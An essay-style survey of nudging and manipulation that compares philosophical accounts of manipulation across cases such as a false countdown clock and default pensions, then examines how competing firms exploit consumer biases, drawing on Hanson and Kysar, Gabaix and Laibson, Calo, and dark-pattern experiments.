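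Savers offer somewhat better evidence for Sunstein's side. Thaler and Sunstein describe Save More Tomorrow, a scheme in which employees agree in advance to save more each time they get a raise. At the first company to try it, participants increased their saving from 3.5 to 11.6 percent of their pay over three raises. They had to sign up, which suggests that they wanted to save more in future. Few later dropped out, but this is weaker evidence because staying in took no effort.

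A planner who does not know what Ana wants could require her to choose, by giving her a form with no preset rate. Requiring this kind of active choice produces higher enrolment than asking people to opt in, and lower enrolment than asking them to opt out. Thaler and Sunstein accept it as one option, but they note that many employees would prefer not to choose, so requiring them to is also somewhat paternalistic. Ana's answer may well also depend on the form's design, such as whether it lists rates from 1 to 5 percent or from 5 to 15.

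Some mistakes are clear to everyone. When a change in the law let the University of Chicago's staff pay for parking out of untaxed income, the university made this the default. Sunstein and Thaler suspect that otherwise many professors, probably including themselves, would have lost the sign-up form and paid substantially more for parking that cost up to $1,200 a year. Infante and colleagues accept a similar case, in which consumers pick an expensive tariff for exactly the same energy. In both examples, the cheaper option is better whatever anyone thinks of it. Ana's case would be closer to these if her employer added 50 cents to every dollar she saved, up to 6 percent of her pay, because staying at 3 percent would then forfeit $600 a year. Even so, she might need the $100 a month for rent.

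Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, defends purification by appealing to structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together, not how good the reasoning behind them is. Beck argues this removes the need for an inner agent. Coherence may well require Ana not to think both that 3 percent is better than 6 and that 6 is better than 3, but it does not tell her which view to drop.

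### Rules of thumb and boosting

Hausman once defended purification, but in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges* (2022) he gives it up for cases like Ana's, where a default shapes a preference that did not exist before. He keeps it for choices based on false beliefs, as when Hamlet's mother drinks wine she does not know is poisoned. In other cases, he would have planners rely on rules of thumb about prudence that hold for most people, such as that saving for retirement is wise, so they need not claim to know what Ana truly prefers.

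Hausman's version is probably the most defensible form of the programme, but it largely abandons the promise to defer to the chooser and relies instead on the planner's generalisation. That generalisation will be wrong for some people, such as an employee with expensive debts, who are protected only if they actually opt out. Rebonato's doubt is therefore a more serious problem for Hausman's version than for the original.

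Till Grüne-Yanoff and Ralph Hertwig favour boosting, which means improving people's ability to make decisions instead of rearranging their options. One boost teaches people to turn probabilities into counts. Suppose that 1 percent of people have a disease, and that a test detects 90 percent of cases but also flags 9 percent of healthy people. Among 1,000 people, 10 have the disease and 9 of them test positive, as do about 89 of the 990 who are healthy. So only 9 in 98 positive results, or about 9 percent, are correct, though many would guess that a positive result means the disease is very likely. Peter Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer taught this method in under two hours, and found that people retained it better than Bayes' formula.

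Boosts can also help people manage money. Alejandro Drexler, Greg Fischer and Antoinette Schoar ran randomised trials with owners of very small businesses in the Dominican Republic. Standard accounting lessons had no significant effect, while lessons in a few simple rules of thumb improved the owners' business practices.

A planner can teach Ana how savings grow without knowing her true preference, or whether she has one. Ana can also use the skill elsewhere, just as a traveller who has learned to look for pre-ticked boxes can spot them on any booking site. But training takes time, and it doesn't help people who skip it. The employer will still need a rule for anyone who never returns the form.

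## When influence on a choice counts as manipulation

Whatever rule the employer adopts for people who never return the form, it will steer them. Many critics of nudging call this manipulation, and supporters cannot answer them just by showing that the nudge is weak or that it does people good. Much depends on what manipulation is. Philosophers have proposed several definitions, which give different results in four cases:

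- A cafeteria director puts the salad first because she wants diners to eat more of it.
- An employer enrols new staff in a pension and lets them leave by returning a form.
- A government requires cigarette packs to carry a photograph of a diseased lung.
- A shopping site shows a clock counting down the last ten minutes of a discount, and the clock restarts when it reaches zero.

Hardly anyone would defend the clock, so a definition that misses it is in trouble. The other three are more contested.

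### Bypassing reason, trickery and pressure

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026), the philosopher Robert Noggle groups most definitions by whether they treat manipulation as influence that bypasses reason, as trickery, or as pressure.

The idea of bypassing reason fits subliminal advertising as people usually imagine it, where a message too brief to notice makes them want a drink. Noggle thinks stories of its power are almost certainly exaggerated. Taken this literally, the definition covers very little of ordinary life. The diner still picks a dish, and the smoker still decides whether to buy the pack. The definition doesn't even cover the false countdown clock, where the problem is that the seller lies. A shopper who wants a pair of shoes and believes the price will rise in ten minutes is reasoning quite well when she buys them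 now.

A looser version counts any non-rational influence as manipulation. The photograph of the lung then qualifies, at least for smokers who already know the risks, because it gives them a feeling and no new information. But dressing up for a job interview would also qualify, as would asking a bully to imagine being the victim. One could widen "reason" to include appropriate emotions, but deciding which emotional appeals are appropriate is close to the original question of which influences are manipulative.

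Defining manipulation as trickery explains the clock much better. In a 1996 paper, Noggle argued that beliefs, desires and emotions each have an ideal. A belief should be true, an emotion should suit the situation, and attention should go to what matters most for the choice. A manipulator tries to make someone fall short of these ideals. The clock gives the shopper a false belief and a hurry she has no reason to feel. The photograph causes fear, but smoking does cause disease, so the fear is fitting unless the picture greatly exaggerates the danger. The salad gets extra attention, which the director thinks it deserves. The pension is harder to judge. An employee may read a preset rate of 3 percent as a recommendation, and she is mistaken if the employer chose it to keep its own contributions low.

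Supporters of the trickery view disagree about how to judge whether a belief or reason is faulty. Noggle, in 1996, and Claudia Mills go by what the influencer thinks, while Jason Hanna goes by the facts. Suppose a pharmacist sincerely believes in a worthless remedy and frightens customers into buying it. He manipulates them on Hanna's view, but not on Mills's or Noggle's 1996 view.

No account of manipulation as trickery easily explains nagging or peer pressure, where everyone may know what is going on. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King described a patient who takes a drug because the doctor will be upset otherwise. The patient is not convinced and could refuse, but refusing would be awkward. They count this kind of pressure, which is stronger than argument but weaker than coercion, as one form of manipulation. The salad and the photograph involve no such pressure, and the pension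 involves only the small effort of returning a form. The clock hurries the shopper, but so would a genuine deadline, which few people would call manipulative.

Joel Rudinow proposed in 1978 that manipulation works either by deception or by playing on a supposed weakness. This covers more cases but leaves it unclear why such different tactics both count as manipulation. In his 2025 book, Noggle suggests that both involve a mistake. Someone who falls for a trick adopts a faulty belief, desire or emotion, while someone who gives in to pressure acts against their own better judgment. This fits a father who buys his nagging daughter a phone while still thinking it unwise, but it does not obviously fit one who decides that a quiet evening is worth the price of the phone. Shlomo Cohen, also in 2025, gave up on a strict definition and treated influences as more or less manipulative depending on how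 closely they resemble the clear cases, with no sharp boundary.

### Nudges that work in the dark

Some defenders of nudges argue that since every cafeteria has some layout, choosing one on purpose cannot be manipulative. Noggle responds with the example of a crowded subway car, where passengers will inevitably bump into each other. Jones, on his way to a job interview, uses the crowd as cover to bump a rival candidate out of the door just as it closes. Jones is still to blame, even though some bumping was inevitable. *Nudge and the Manipulation of Choice* similarly argues that policymakers take on responsibilities when they intentionally intervene in people's lives.

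In *The Ethics of Nudge* (2008), the philosopher Luc Bovens worried that nudges "work best in the dark". If students learn that a cafeteria arranged its food to improve their diet, the arrangement may influence them less. That is an empirical guess, but Bovens also makes a moral point that doesn't depend on it, which is that a diner who takes the first dish because it is first is acting on something she would not regard as a reason.

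Bovens asks why Thaler and Sunstein accept the cafeteria but reject subliminal images. A government could be open about this type of influence by announcing that it will splice pictures of happy carrot-eaters into television programmes, but viewers still could not spot any particular picture without special equipment. In the cafeteria, a watchful diner can see that the salad comes first and work out why. Bovens requires that anyone who pays attention be able to detect each individual nudge, even if no sign explains it, so that people who object can expose it.

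This is a sensible safeguard, but a dishonest influence can still pass it. For example, a shopper can discover that the clock is false by waiting ten minutes.

Yashar Saghai (2013), in *Salvaging the concept of nudge*, asks instead how much control people keep. A nudge preserves freedom of choice, in his view, if it leaves the options intact and the person could easily do otherwise if she wanted to. That takes three things:

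1. She is able to become aware of the pressure on her.
2. She is able to inhibit the inclination it triggers.
3. Nothing in the influence or her circumstances makes either of these much harder.

The diner does not need to be told about the nudge. Saghai cites psychological evidence that people monitor their own behaviour without realising it, and that their attention is drawn to conflicts with their aims, so a diner who came for lasagne will probably notice that she is reaching for salad. The clock probably fails the third condition, because it rushes people who would otherwise stop and think.

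Saghai concedes that his test does not apply when an influence creates a preference where the person had none. This is a large gap, because it leaves out people like Ana, who would have kept whichever contribution rate her employer preset. Since she wanted no other rate, nobody can say whether she could easily have resisted the preset one if she had wanted to.

Martin Wilkinson, who teaches politics at the University of Auckland, considers the nudger's intentions as well as the method when judging whether a nudge is manipulative. His water bill shows how much water an average family uses. Some customers might cut down just to match the norm, which one could call manipulation. But when Wilkinson saw that his household was above average, he took the figure as ordinary evidence, looked for a leak and fixed it. The technique alone therefore cannot determine whether the bill manipulates customers.

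On this view, an employer who enrols staff in a pension by default, but is happy for them to opt out if they have good reasons, is not manipulating anyone, because the employer is not trying to control what they do. Officials who say they will try a nudge first and regulate if it fails do want a particular result, so they are manipulating people if their method is also underhand. Wilkinson adds that manipulation can stop being wrong if the person agrees to it. He took eight years to join a pension scheme and would have been glad if his employer had enrolled him. His test is persuasive about the pension, but it does not settle whether the salad nudge is manipulative, because the director wants people to eat the salad and it is disputed whether putting it first is underhand.

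In *The Ethics of Influence* (2016), Sunstein defines an influence as manipulative to the extent that it "does not sufficiently engage or appeal to" the influenced person's capacity for reflection. This allows for degrees, which seems right, but the definition depends heavily on the word "sufficiently". Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum point out a difficulty in *Online Manipulation* (2019). Sunstein accepts that hidden manipulation of a kidnapper may be justified to save the victim. But if it is justified, the kidnapper presumably got as much chance to reflect as he was owed. His reflection was then sufficiently engaged, so by Sunstein's definition nobody manipulated him.

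Sunstein could avoid this problem by measuring "sufficiently" against ordinary good deliberation instead of what each person is owed, but he would then have to describe that standard. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in his 2025 book *Manipulation* he doubts that the everyday concept has a precise definition, but proposes a legal right against certain forms of manipulation, for which a rough definition is enough. He applies this proposal to artificial intelligence, deepfakes and "sludge", the deliberate use of obstacles to discourage people from doing something. This approach is reasonable for lawmakers, who can ban false countdown clocks without first deciding whether displaying salad prominently is manipulative.

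### The hidden-influence account

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, who study the ethics of information technology, wanted a definition that would identify manipulation online. In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), they define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decision-making by targeting and exploiting its weaknesses.

An influence must be intentional to count as manipulation, so warm weather does not manipulate people even if it leads them to buy ice cream. Intention matters because people already expect chance to affect them in ways they do not notice, but they do not expect someone else to interfere secretly in their decisions.

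To count as manipulation, the influence must also be covert, which means that the person is unaware of it and could not easily become aware of it by trying to understand the decision. Sunstein had objected that hiddenness is too hard to pin down, and questioned whether a government would have to explain the psychology of disgust on every cigarette pack with a graphic warning. Susser and colleagues reply that it would not, because smokers can tell roughly that health officials are using the picture to put them off smoking, partly by frightening them. But if alcohol companies had secretly bribed officials to introduce the pictures so that smokers would take up drinking instead, the influence would be hidden, because it would rely on smokers making a normally safe but false assumption about the pictures' purpose.

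The weakness may be common to most people, such as susceptibility to framing, or particular to one person, such as a teenager's feeling of failure on a bad day. In the longer paper, Susser and colleagues say that the only strictly necessary condition for manipulation is that the influence is intentionally hidden. Exploiting a weakness is how the manipulator imposes that influence, and targeting a particular person's weaknesses makes the manipulation more effective and more worrying.

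They distinguish manipulation from persuasion and coercion by whether people understand what is influencing them. They imagine a car dealer who wants her sales staff to work late. She can argue that customers stay out longer on summer evenings, or offer overtime pay. Both are persuasion, because she openly gives the staff reasons and leaves the decision to them. If she threatens to fire anyone who goes home, she coerces them by removing every acceptable alternative, but they still know why they are staying. If she has no power to fire anyone, however, the threat is a bluff, and she manipulates them by giving them a false picture of their options.

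By this standard, the false clock is clearly manipulation and the cigarette warning is not. Whether the pension default is manipulation depends on how the employer presents it. A clear letter explaining the default hides nothing, but an employer who buries the notice and counts on nobody finding it is close to manipulating staff. It is doubtful that the cafeteria nudge is manipulation, because most diners could guess that caterers put what they want people to take at the front, so the layout violates no assumption that diners rely on. Susser and colleagues nevertheless call it "plausibly manipulative", because it is meant to work outside people's awareness and uses a bias.

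### Guilt trips and careless influence

Suppose a mother tells her son every Sunday that she will be alone again at Christmas. He knows what she is doing, and he cancels his skiing holiday. Many people would call this manipulative, even though she hides nothing from him.

Susser and colleagues respond to such cases by arguing that if the son cannot resist, his mother has coerced him, and if he can resist but doesn't, he has simply acted on a bad reason. Either way, he knows why he is staying at home. They add in their shorter paper that an open guilt trip is often a covert one that has failed.

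The dilemma is not very convincing. They define coercion as leaving someone no acceptable alternative, and a skiing holiday remains acceptable however guilty the son feels. The mother also need not have tried to hide anything. Their account seems to describe one important kind of manipulation but miss another.

Uber's app lined up a driver's next ride before the current one had ended, leaving little time to decide whether to stop for the day. Susser and colleagues judge that this is not obviously manipulative, since drivers probably understood what the app was doing and felt pressured rather than tricked. They allow that it may be objectionable on other grounds.

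The philosopher Michael Klenk drops the requirement that manipulation be hidden, and in *Interpersonal Manipulation* he also rejects the trickery view. He argues that manipulators are careless, in that they choose a method without regard to whether it reveals to people any reason for doing what the manipulator wants. The mother who uses guilt and the seller who uses the clock are both careless in this way, because they chose their methods for their effect. Whether the photograph on the cigarette pack is manipulative depends on how officials picked it. It is manipulative if they simply used whichever image cut sales most, but not if they wanted smokers to grasp what the disease is like, since they then took care to reveal a reason.

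Defining manipulation as careless influence makes the category very broad, however. Customers don't learn why salad is worth eating from seeing it first, so by this definition a cafeteria director who puts it there only because it works is manipulating them. A job applicant in a borrowed suit may be manipulative too. If the definition is this broad, calling something manipulation is not a serious accusation by itself.

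### What manipulation does to autonomy

People can object to manipulation even when it leaves them better off. The usual explanation is that it damages their autonomy, the capacity to make their own choices. Susser and colleagues divide autonomy into the ability to deliberate competently and the ability to endorse one's reasons as one's own. They require only that people can roughly explain a decision when they think about it afterwards, not that they examine every step they take.

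The shopper can explain why she bought the shoes, but her explanation is wrong. She believes she bought them because the price was about to rise, but the seller invented that reason. On this view, she has a complaint even if she would have bought them anyway. Susser and colleagues quote the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who wants to choose the furniture for his apartment even though a decorator might do it better.

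Sarah Buss doubts that autonomy explains much about manipulation. She argues that manipulators usually rely on their targets to make a choice, so they do not take the choice away. She also argues that autonomous people would not reject all manipulation, since courtship often involves a lot of it. Noggle raises a further difficulty, using the example of a woman who has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back. A friend manipulates her into sticking to her decision. The manipulation seems to support her autonomy, yet helping her honestly would have been better.

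One reply is that the friend briefly reduced her autonomy but increased it overall. Another, from Massimo Renzo, is that manipulators use a person's ability to reason as a tool for their own ends, even when the end is that person's happiness. Sophie Gibert thinks manipulation is wrong only when it infringes some independent right. The influence in the clock example is wrong on any of these views. The salad example is much harder to judge, and even Susser and colleagues accept that a benefit can justify a manipulative nudge.

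Appeals to autonomy can also be condescending. The economists George Akerlof and Robert Shiller described many sales practices as manipulative. Sarah Skwire accused them of inferring manipulation from purchases by poorer people that the two economists considered unwise. Her criticism is useful to anyone who studies influence, because an odd purchase is not evidence of manipulation.

### An influencer without intentions

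Suppose nobody at the shop decides to deceive anyone. The owner installs software that tests thousands of versions of the page and keeps whichever sells most, which turns out to be one with a countdown clock that restarts. Noggle discusses a similar algorithm. Yeung's hypernudges, which software keeps revising for each user, make such cases more pressing.

On the hidden-influence account, the page does not meet the intention condition, because the software has no intentions and the owner meant to make sales, not to deceive. Nor is the influence covert as Susser and colleagues define it, because nobody meant to hide it, even though the shopper is unaware that the clock is false. The page does exploit people's fear of missing a bargain, but nobody aimed at that weakness. The account therefore implies that a clock designed by a marketer is manipulative and an identical clock found by software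 is not, which is hard to accept because both mislead the shopper in exactly the same way.

Wilkinson's view has the same problem because it requires an agent who wants control. So does any version of trickery that depends on what the influencer believes. Judging the shopper's belief by the facts avoids that dependence, but Hanna's definition still requires someone to influence the shopper intentionally. Sunstein's and Saghai's tests work best here because they concern the shopper's reflection and her ability to resist. Klenk's is harder to apply. The software is indifferent to whether it reveals reasons, but only because it doesn't care about anything, and calling it careless only makes sense if someone should have taken care.

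The owner is the obvious candidate. Noggle suggests that an algorithm might count as manipulative when its designer did not take enough care to prevent manipulation. Susser and colleagues call a strategy a manipulative practice if a reasonable person should expect it to result in manipulation, so critics need not prove what happened in each user's mind. An owner who tells software to maximise sales and never checks what it does could well be engaged in such a practice. This approach assigns blame fairly when anyone could have seen the clock on the page, but it works less well if the software finds an influence that nobody would recognise.

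The table applies the main accounts to the four cases, as well as to the guilt trip and the clock that software found. The verdict on the salad case is Susser and colleagues' own, and their longer paper covers the cigarette warning. Most of the other verdicts are inferences from the accounts' definitions.

| Case | Bypasses reason | Trickery | Pressure | Too little reflection (Sunstein) | Hidden influence | Carelessness (Klenk) |
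|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salad placed first | Partly | Probably not | No | Probably | Plausibly | Yes, if chosen only because it works |
| Preset pension | Partly | Only if the default misleads | Slight | Depends on the notice | Only if the employer hides it | Yes, if chosen only because it works |
| Graphic cigarette warning | Only on a loose reading | No, if the fear fits the risk | No | Debatable | No | Depends how officials chose it |
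| False clock, designed by a marketer | Not literally | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Open guilt trip | Only on a loose reading | Only if the guilt is undeserved | Yes | Debatable | No | Yes |
| False clock, found by software | Not literally | Only if no intention is needed | Partly | Yes | No, read strictly | Yes, if the owner took too little care |

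## Why competing firms exploit consumers' biases

The shop owner in the last example used software to find the page that sold most, but competition between shops could have produced the same page. Suppose a hundred shops design their pages by guesswork, and a few add a countdown clock that restarts. If the clock raises sales, those shops grow, their rivals copy them or close, and eventually most of the surviving shops have clocks.

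In *Taking Behavioralism Seriously*, the legal scholars Hanson and Kysar (1999) built a theory of "market manipulation" on this kind of reasoning. They used the term to mean firms' exploitation of consumers' cognitive biases for profit, not the rigging of share prices.

### From predictable mistakes to profitable ones

Hanson and Kysar wrote about products liability, the law that determines who pays when a product injures someone. Scholars in the field disagreed about whether consumers overestimate or underestimate the dangers of what they buy, and each side could cite biases in its favour. Someone who has climbed ladders for years without falling may think them safer than they are, while someone who has just watched a vivid news report about a fall may overestimate the danger. Hanson and Kysar concluded that psychology could not settle the disagreement, because the biases have opposing effects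 and nobody can predict which will be stronger.

Hanson and Kysar thought the debate had left out the seller. Other scholars treated biases as having a fixed effect on consumers, even though a ladder manufacturer, for example, chooses the packaging, the advertisements and much of the wording of the warning. Hanson and Kysar compared the manufacturer to a psychologist running a survey on framing. A psychologist who hopes for an interesting result will probably write questions that produce one, so knowing what the psychologist wants helps predict whether the survey will find a framing effect.

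Their argument has four steps:

1. People make systematic mistakes that depend on how someone presents information to them, and they do not easily unlearn these mistakes.
2. Sellers control much of the presentation.
3. Sellers earn more when customers underestimate a product's risks or overestimate its benefits.
4. A firm that exploits the mistakes therefore takes business from one that does not, which must follow or lose out.

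An example with invented figures shows how the third step works. A ladder is worth $100 to a buyer, apart from the risk of injury, which costs her $20 on average. If she knows this, she will pay at most $80. If cheerful packaging leads her to estimate that cost at $5, she will pay up to $95, so the manufacturer can charge $15 more for the same ladder.

In the fourth step of the theory, Hanson and Kysar predict that "only firms that capitalize on consumer cognitive anomalies survive", whether or not any manager intends this. Firms can even exploit biases that psychologists have not yet discovered, because a firm that happens to exploit one will prosper without understanding it.

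This incentive argument predicts what firms will do based on what earns them money, much as alignment researchers predict what a trained system will do based on what raises its score.

In a follow-up article, Hanson and Kysar favoured enterprise liability, which also changes manufacturers' incentives. Under it, a manufacturer pays for the injuries its products cause even if it was not careless. If the ladder's manufacturer has to cover the $20, it gains nothing by making the risk look like $5. Enterprise liability suits products that injure people, but it does little for customers who simply pay too much.

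In a companion article, Hanson and Kysar gathered evidence from supermarkets, petrol stations and, above all, the cigarette industry, which they considered the most dependent on market manipulation. That industry illustrates what firms can do but is a poor guide to how common such manipulation is. The theory is also hard to test, because Hanson and Kysar decline to predict which biases firms will exploit and allow for biases nobody has named. Almost any successful advertisement could therefore count as evidence for it.

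They also call manipulation an "inevitable result of the competitive market", which many economists would dispute. If one firm is fooling its customers, a rival should be able to win them over by telling them so. The economist Carl Shapiro argued in 1995 that a manufacturer could do this in markets where customers buy a machine and then its supplies, by charging more for the machine and less for the supplies, and advertising the lower total.

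### Why an honest rival may win no customers

In *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets* (2006), the economists Gabaix and Laibson showed that Shapiro's honest manufacturer may attract no customers. Their model has two kinds of customer. Sophisticated customers think about the cost of extras before they buy, and expect hidden prices to be high. Unaware customers compare only the headline prices. Gabaix and Laibson illustrate the model with a hotel, but their printer example follows the same logic. The figures here are invented.

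Suppose a printer costs $100 to make and its ink costs nothing to make. Buyers who don't think about the ink in advance end up paying $60 for it. Assume at first that all buyers are like this. A firm that sells the printer for $50 takes in $110 per customer, a profit of $10, so a rival can undercut it at $45. The undercutting stops when the printer's price reaches $40, because the printer and ink payments together then just cover the $100 cost.

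An honest firm now enters, charging $100 for the printer and giving the ink away. Unaware buyers compare this price with the competitor's $40 and ignore the honest firm. The firm then pays for advertisements that explain the trick. One buyer who reads them realizes he can buy the $40 printer and avoid the expensive ink by printing less or in draft mode, an inconvenience equivalent to losing $10. This is equivalent to paying $50 in total, so he prefers it to the honest firm's $100 printer. The honest firm has taught him how to take advantage of its competitor's low printer price, but it still has no customers.

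Gabaix and Laibson call this the "curse of debiasing". The competitor has no reason to educate Ben either, since it loses $60 on him. Only the unaware buyers would gain from acting differently, and they do not know it.

The model changes Hanson and Kysar's picture. Firms still exploit customers' biases, but in a fully competitive market they don't make extra profit from it, because they use the money from ink to lower printer prices. Low profits therefore don't prove that an industry treats its customers honestly. Customers like Ben benefit, and how much they benefit depends on how many others remain unaware. If half of all buyers are unaware, each printer brings in an average of $30 from ink, so its price falls to $70. Sophisticated buyers then pay $80 in all, including their trouble, while unaware buyers pay $130.

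### When hiding the price fails

If a share *s* of buyers is unaware, the printer sells for 100 − 60*s* dollars. A sophisticated buyer pays that plus $10 of trouble, and prefers the honest firm's $100 printer if it is cheaper. Hiding the ink price therefore works only if

100 − 60*s* + 10 < 100, which means *s* > 10/60, or one-sixth.

In general, the unaware share must exceed the cost of avoiding the extra divided by its price.

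| Unaware share of buyers | Printer price with hidden ink price | Total for a sophisticated buyer | Total for an unaware buyer | Honest firm's price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly all | $40 | $50 | $100 | $100 |
| Half | $70 | $80 | $130 | $100 |
| One-tenth | $94 | $104 | $154 | $100 |

In the last row, sophisticated buyers would leave for the honest firm, so the arrangement cannot last. Firms then do best to advertise the ink at $10 and sell the printer for $90, so everyone pays $100. Sophisticated buyers would avoid the ink if it were priced above $10.

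Hiding charges also becomes harder when people learn from experience. Suppose that a printer needs four cartridges over its life, and that an unaware buyer pays $60 for the first and then learns to avoid the charge. Each unaware buyer still contributes only $60, but a sophisticated buyer must now make $10 worth of effort four times. The unaware share has to exceed two-thirds before the cheap printer is the better deal for sophisticated buyers. Consumer magazines can reduce that share further, though Gabaix and Laibson note that some of them have their own reasons to give bad advice. But the share can also rise as new customers arrive, old ones forget, and firms invent new charges.

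Real markets can easily meet the condition. According to a 2003 study by the economist Robert Hall, only 3 percent of printer owners said they knew the cost of printing when they bought the machine. In a British Treasury survey, about half of bank customers said they had no idea what their bank charged for common services. Gabaix and Laibson acknowledge that this ignorance does not prove that firms hide prices, since some prices are hard to find out anyway. But they found that Hewlett-Packard's website put the cost of printing more clicks away from a printer's home page than any other information about the printer.

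The model is less general than Hanson and Kysar's theory because it covers only charges that customers can avoid fairly easily once they know about them. Nothing in the model would stop a rival from advertising a safer ladder, because a buyer who learns that the first ladder is dangerous has no easy way to make it safe. Competition probably corrects some mistakes but not others, depending on what customers can do once they learn of them.

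### Nudging for profit

Academics took up Hanson and Kysar's idea much more than lawmakers did. About fifteen years later, the legal scholar Ryan Calo searched a legal database and found 238 citations of their first article, only one of them by a court. His 2014 paper, *Digital Market Manipulation*, sums up their theory as "nudging for profit". Calo suspects that regulators ignored it because the stakes had been small. A shopper might pay slightly more or buy something on impulse, and a firm gained little from each trick.

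Calo expected this to change as people shopped more through devices. A website can record what a customer looks at and nearly buys. Its owner designs everything the customer sees, and a phone lets firms approach people who were not thinking of shopping. One marketing study reported that women feel less attractive on Monday mornings and recommended selling beauty products in such "prime vulnerability moments". Calo describes three techniques that could make this kind of selling far more precise.

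In "Digital Market Manipulation", Ryan Calo describes one method that he calls the mass production of bias. Psychologists usually guess at a bias and then test it in a laboratory, and over several decades they have documented a few dozen. A firm with millions of sales records can instead search them for occasions when customers behave unusually in ways that make it money, note the circumstances, and wait for them to recur. If people happen to pay more for silver jewellery after a power cut, the firm can advertise silver after the next one without knowing why. A search through thousands of patterns will also turn up many that are due to chance, as with the unreliable nudge studies, but a large shop can easily retest a pattern.

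In disclosure ratcheting, a firm uses people's biases to get them to reveal information about themselves, then uses that information to get them to reveal more. Experiments had shown that people admit to more bad behaviour on a casual-looking website than on a formal one. They are also more willing to answer a personal question from a computer if it first displays a fact about itself, such as the year it was made. Calo suggests that a firm could use such techniques to ask about impulsiveness or fears, and so learn which biases affect which customers. Lists of people who are easy to cheat, known as "sucker lists", were already on sale.

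Most online advertising tries to show people things they are likely to want, such as toothpaste to someone who has run out. With means-based targeting, a firm would also tailor its sales pitch to each customer. It would tell a customer who tends to follow others that the toothpaste is a best seller, and show "while supplies last" to one who worries about missing out.

Calo admits that he is partly speculating about what firms will do, and later evidence has weakened some of the psychology he uses. He imagines a firm that counts the decisions a person has made on her phone and sends its offer when her willpower runs out. This relies on the theory that people use up a limited supply of willpower during the day. In 2016, 23 laboratories jointly tested a standard version of that effect and found that it was close to zero. Such failures would not prevent the mass production of bias, because it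 does not depend on any particular theory being right.

### Calo's answers to the sceptics

Calo argues that digital firms can adapt to each customer while reaching millions, which he calls "the systemization of the personal". Good salespeople have always sized up their customers, but they can adapt to only one at a time, and mass advertising treats everyone alike. Calo accepts personalisation that helps the customer, such as a site that enlarges its text for someone with poor eyesight. He would have courts and regulators step in only where the interests of firm and customer clearly diverge, as when a florist raises the price for a man who has just quarrelled with his wife.

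This rule is sensible, but it covers too many cases. Buyers and sellers always disagree about price, so the florist's interests diverge from every customer's. The florist seems to do wrong here by using private knowledge of the man's distress, and the rule needs to account for that too.

Calo also answers the objection that nobody is harmed if the customer still wants the flowers. He argues that these techniques can lead people to consume too much of what is bad for them, and to waste time and money on avoiding manipulation. He also considers it a privacy harm when a firm uses what it knows about a person against her, or when she can never tell whether it is doing so. He avoids philosophical disputes about autonomy by defining it, for consumers, as the ability to act in their own interest in the market. By this definition, a firm reduces a person's autonomy when it deliberately targets her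 at a weak moment, even if she is usually a careful shopper.

Critics might also object that the US constitution protects a firm's freedom of speech. Calo thinks they overstate this protection, because courts allow more regulation of commercial speech than of political speech, and because the government could restrict personal data collection without telling firms what to say. He acknowledges that other scholars treat collecting data as a form of speech.

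Calo suggests two remedies. The first is for companies that experiment on their customers to set up review boards, modelled loosely on the committees that approve university research on human subjects. A study of how long cinema audiences will sit through advertisements before demanding a refund, for instance, would get extra scrutiny. The second is to make large platforms offer a paid version, at perhaps ten dollars a month, to users who don't want targeted marketing.

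The review boards would consist of the company's own employees, who would have to reject profitable ideas while the firm's incentives stayed the same. The paid version changes an incentive, because a platform funded by subscriptions has less reason to study its users for advertisers. But Calo concedes that few people may pay, and that those who cannot afford to would need other protection.

### Measuring dark patterns

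The British designer Harry Brignull coined the term "dark pattern" for an interface that steers users into choices that serve the firm but go against the users' interests. Dark patterns are a better test of these theories than cigarette advertising because researchers can count them and experiment with them.

In 2019 Arunesh Mathur and colleagues at Princeton and the University of Chicago published an automated search of about 11,000 shopping websites. They found 1,818 dark patterns on about 11 percent of the sites, and popular sites were more likely to have them. About 140 sites had deceptive countdown clocks, such as ones that restarted or ran out without the offer ending. The researchers also identified 22 outside companies that supplied dark patterns as ready-made features, so a shop could install one without designing it or knowing why it worked.

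These results only partly support Hanson and Kysar. If competition drove out every firm that didn't use dark patterns, far more than 11 percent of sites should have had them. The true share is certainly higher, because the search relied on the text of product and checkout pages and missed tricks of colour and layout, and anything that happened after the sale. Still, many shops seem to survive without the patterns the search could detect.

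A dark pattern may be common without being effective. In *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021) tested the effects in two large experiments with American consumers. In the first, participants answered questions about privacy and were then told that they would be signed up for a data protection plan unless they declined. The plan would be free at first and then carry a monthly charge, and participants believed they would be paying with their own money. According to University of Chicago Law School's *Dark Patterns*, the researchers never charged anyone and explained the deception afterwards.

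One group could simply accept or decline. A second group met a mild dark pattern, which presented acceptance as the recommended choice and put refusal behind a further screen. In the aggressive version, people who tried to refuse also had to sit through several screens about identity theft. Strahilevitz (2022) gives the acceptance rates:

| Design | Accepted the plan | Accepted, if everyone who quit counts as refusing |
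|---|---|---|
| Plain choice | 11% | 11% |
| Mild dark pattern | 26% | 25% |
| Aggressive dark pattern | 42% | 37% |

The aggressive design nearly quadrupled acceptance, but it angered people and drove some of them out of the experiment. The mild design more than doubled acceptance without that backlash, so a firm that wants its customers to return may well prefer it. The mild design also worked better on less educated people. The plan's price had little influence on whether people accepted it.

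These effects are many times larger than the 1.4 percentage points that government nudges achieved on average, but the comparison is misleading because a nudge must be easy to avoid, and these designs worked largely by making refusal difficult. In their second experiment, Luguri and Strahilevitz tested tactics separately. Hiding information, asking trick questions and putting obstacles in the way worked best, while messages urging people to act now did not increase acceptance. Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2024) report a similar pattern in preliminary results from an experiment that varied the cookie notices people saw during real browsing. Hiding the other options behind an extra click raised consent most, and purely visual changes did less.

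The strongest dark patterns seem to rely more on confusion and tedium than on subtle biases. Countdown clocks may be one of the weaker tactics, despite their popularity. If so, competition does not reliably select the tactics that work, and some shops may be copying one another's clocks without benefiting. But this evidence comes from an experiment with a data protection plan, and it may not apply to something like a shoe sale, where people already want the product and may only need hurrying.

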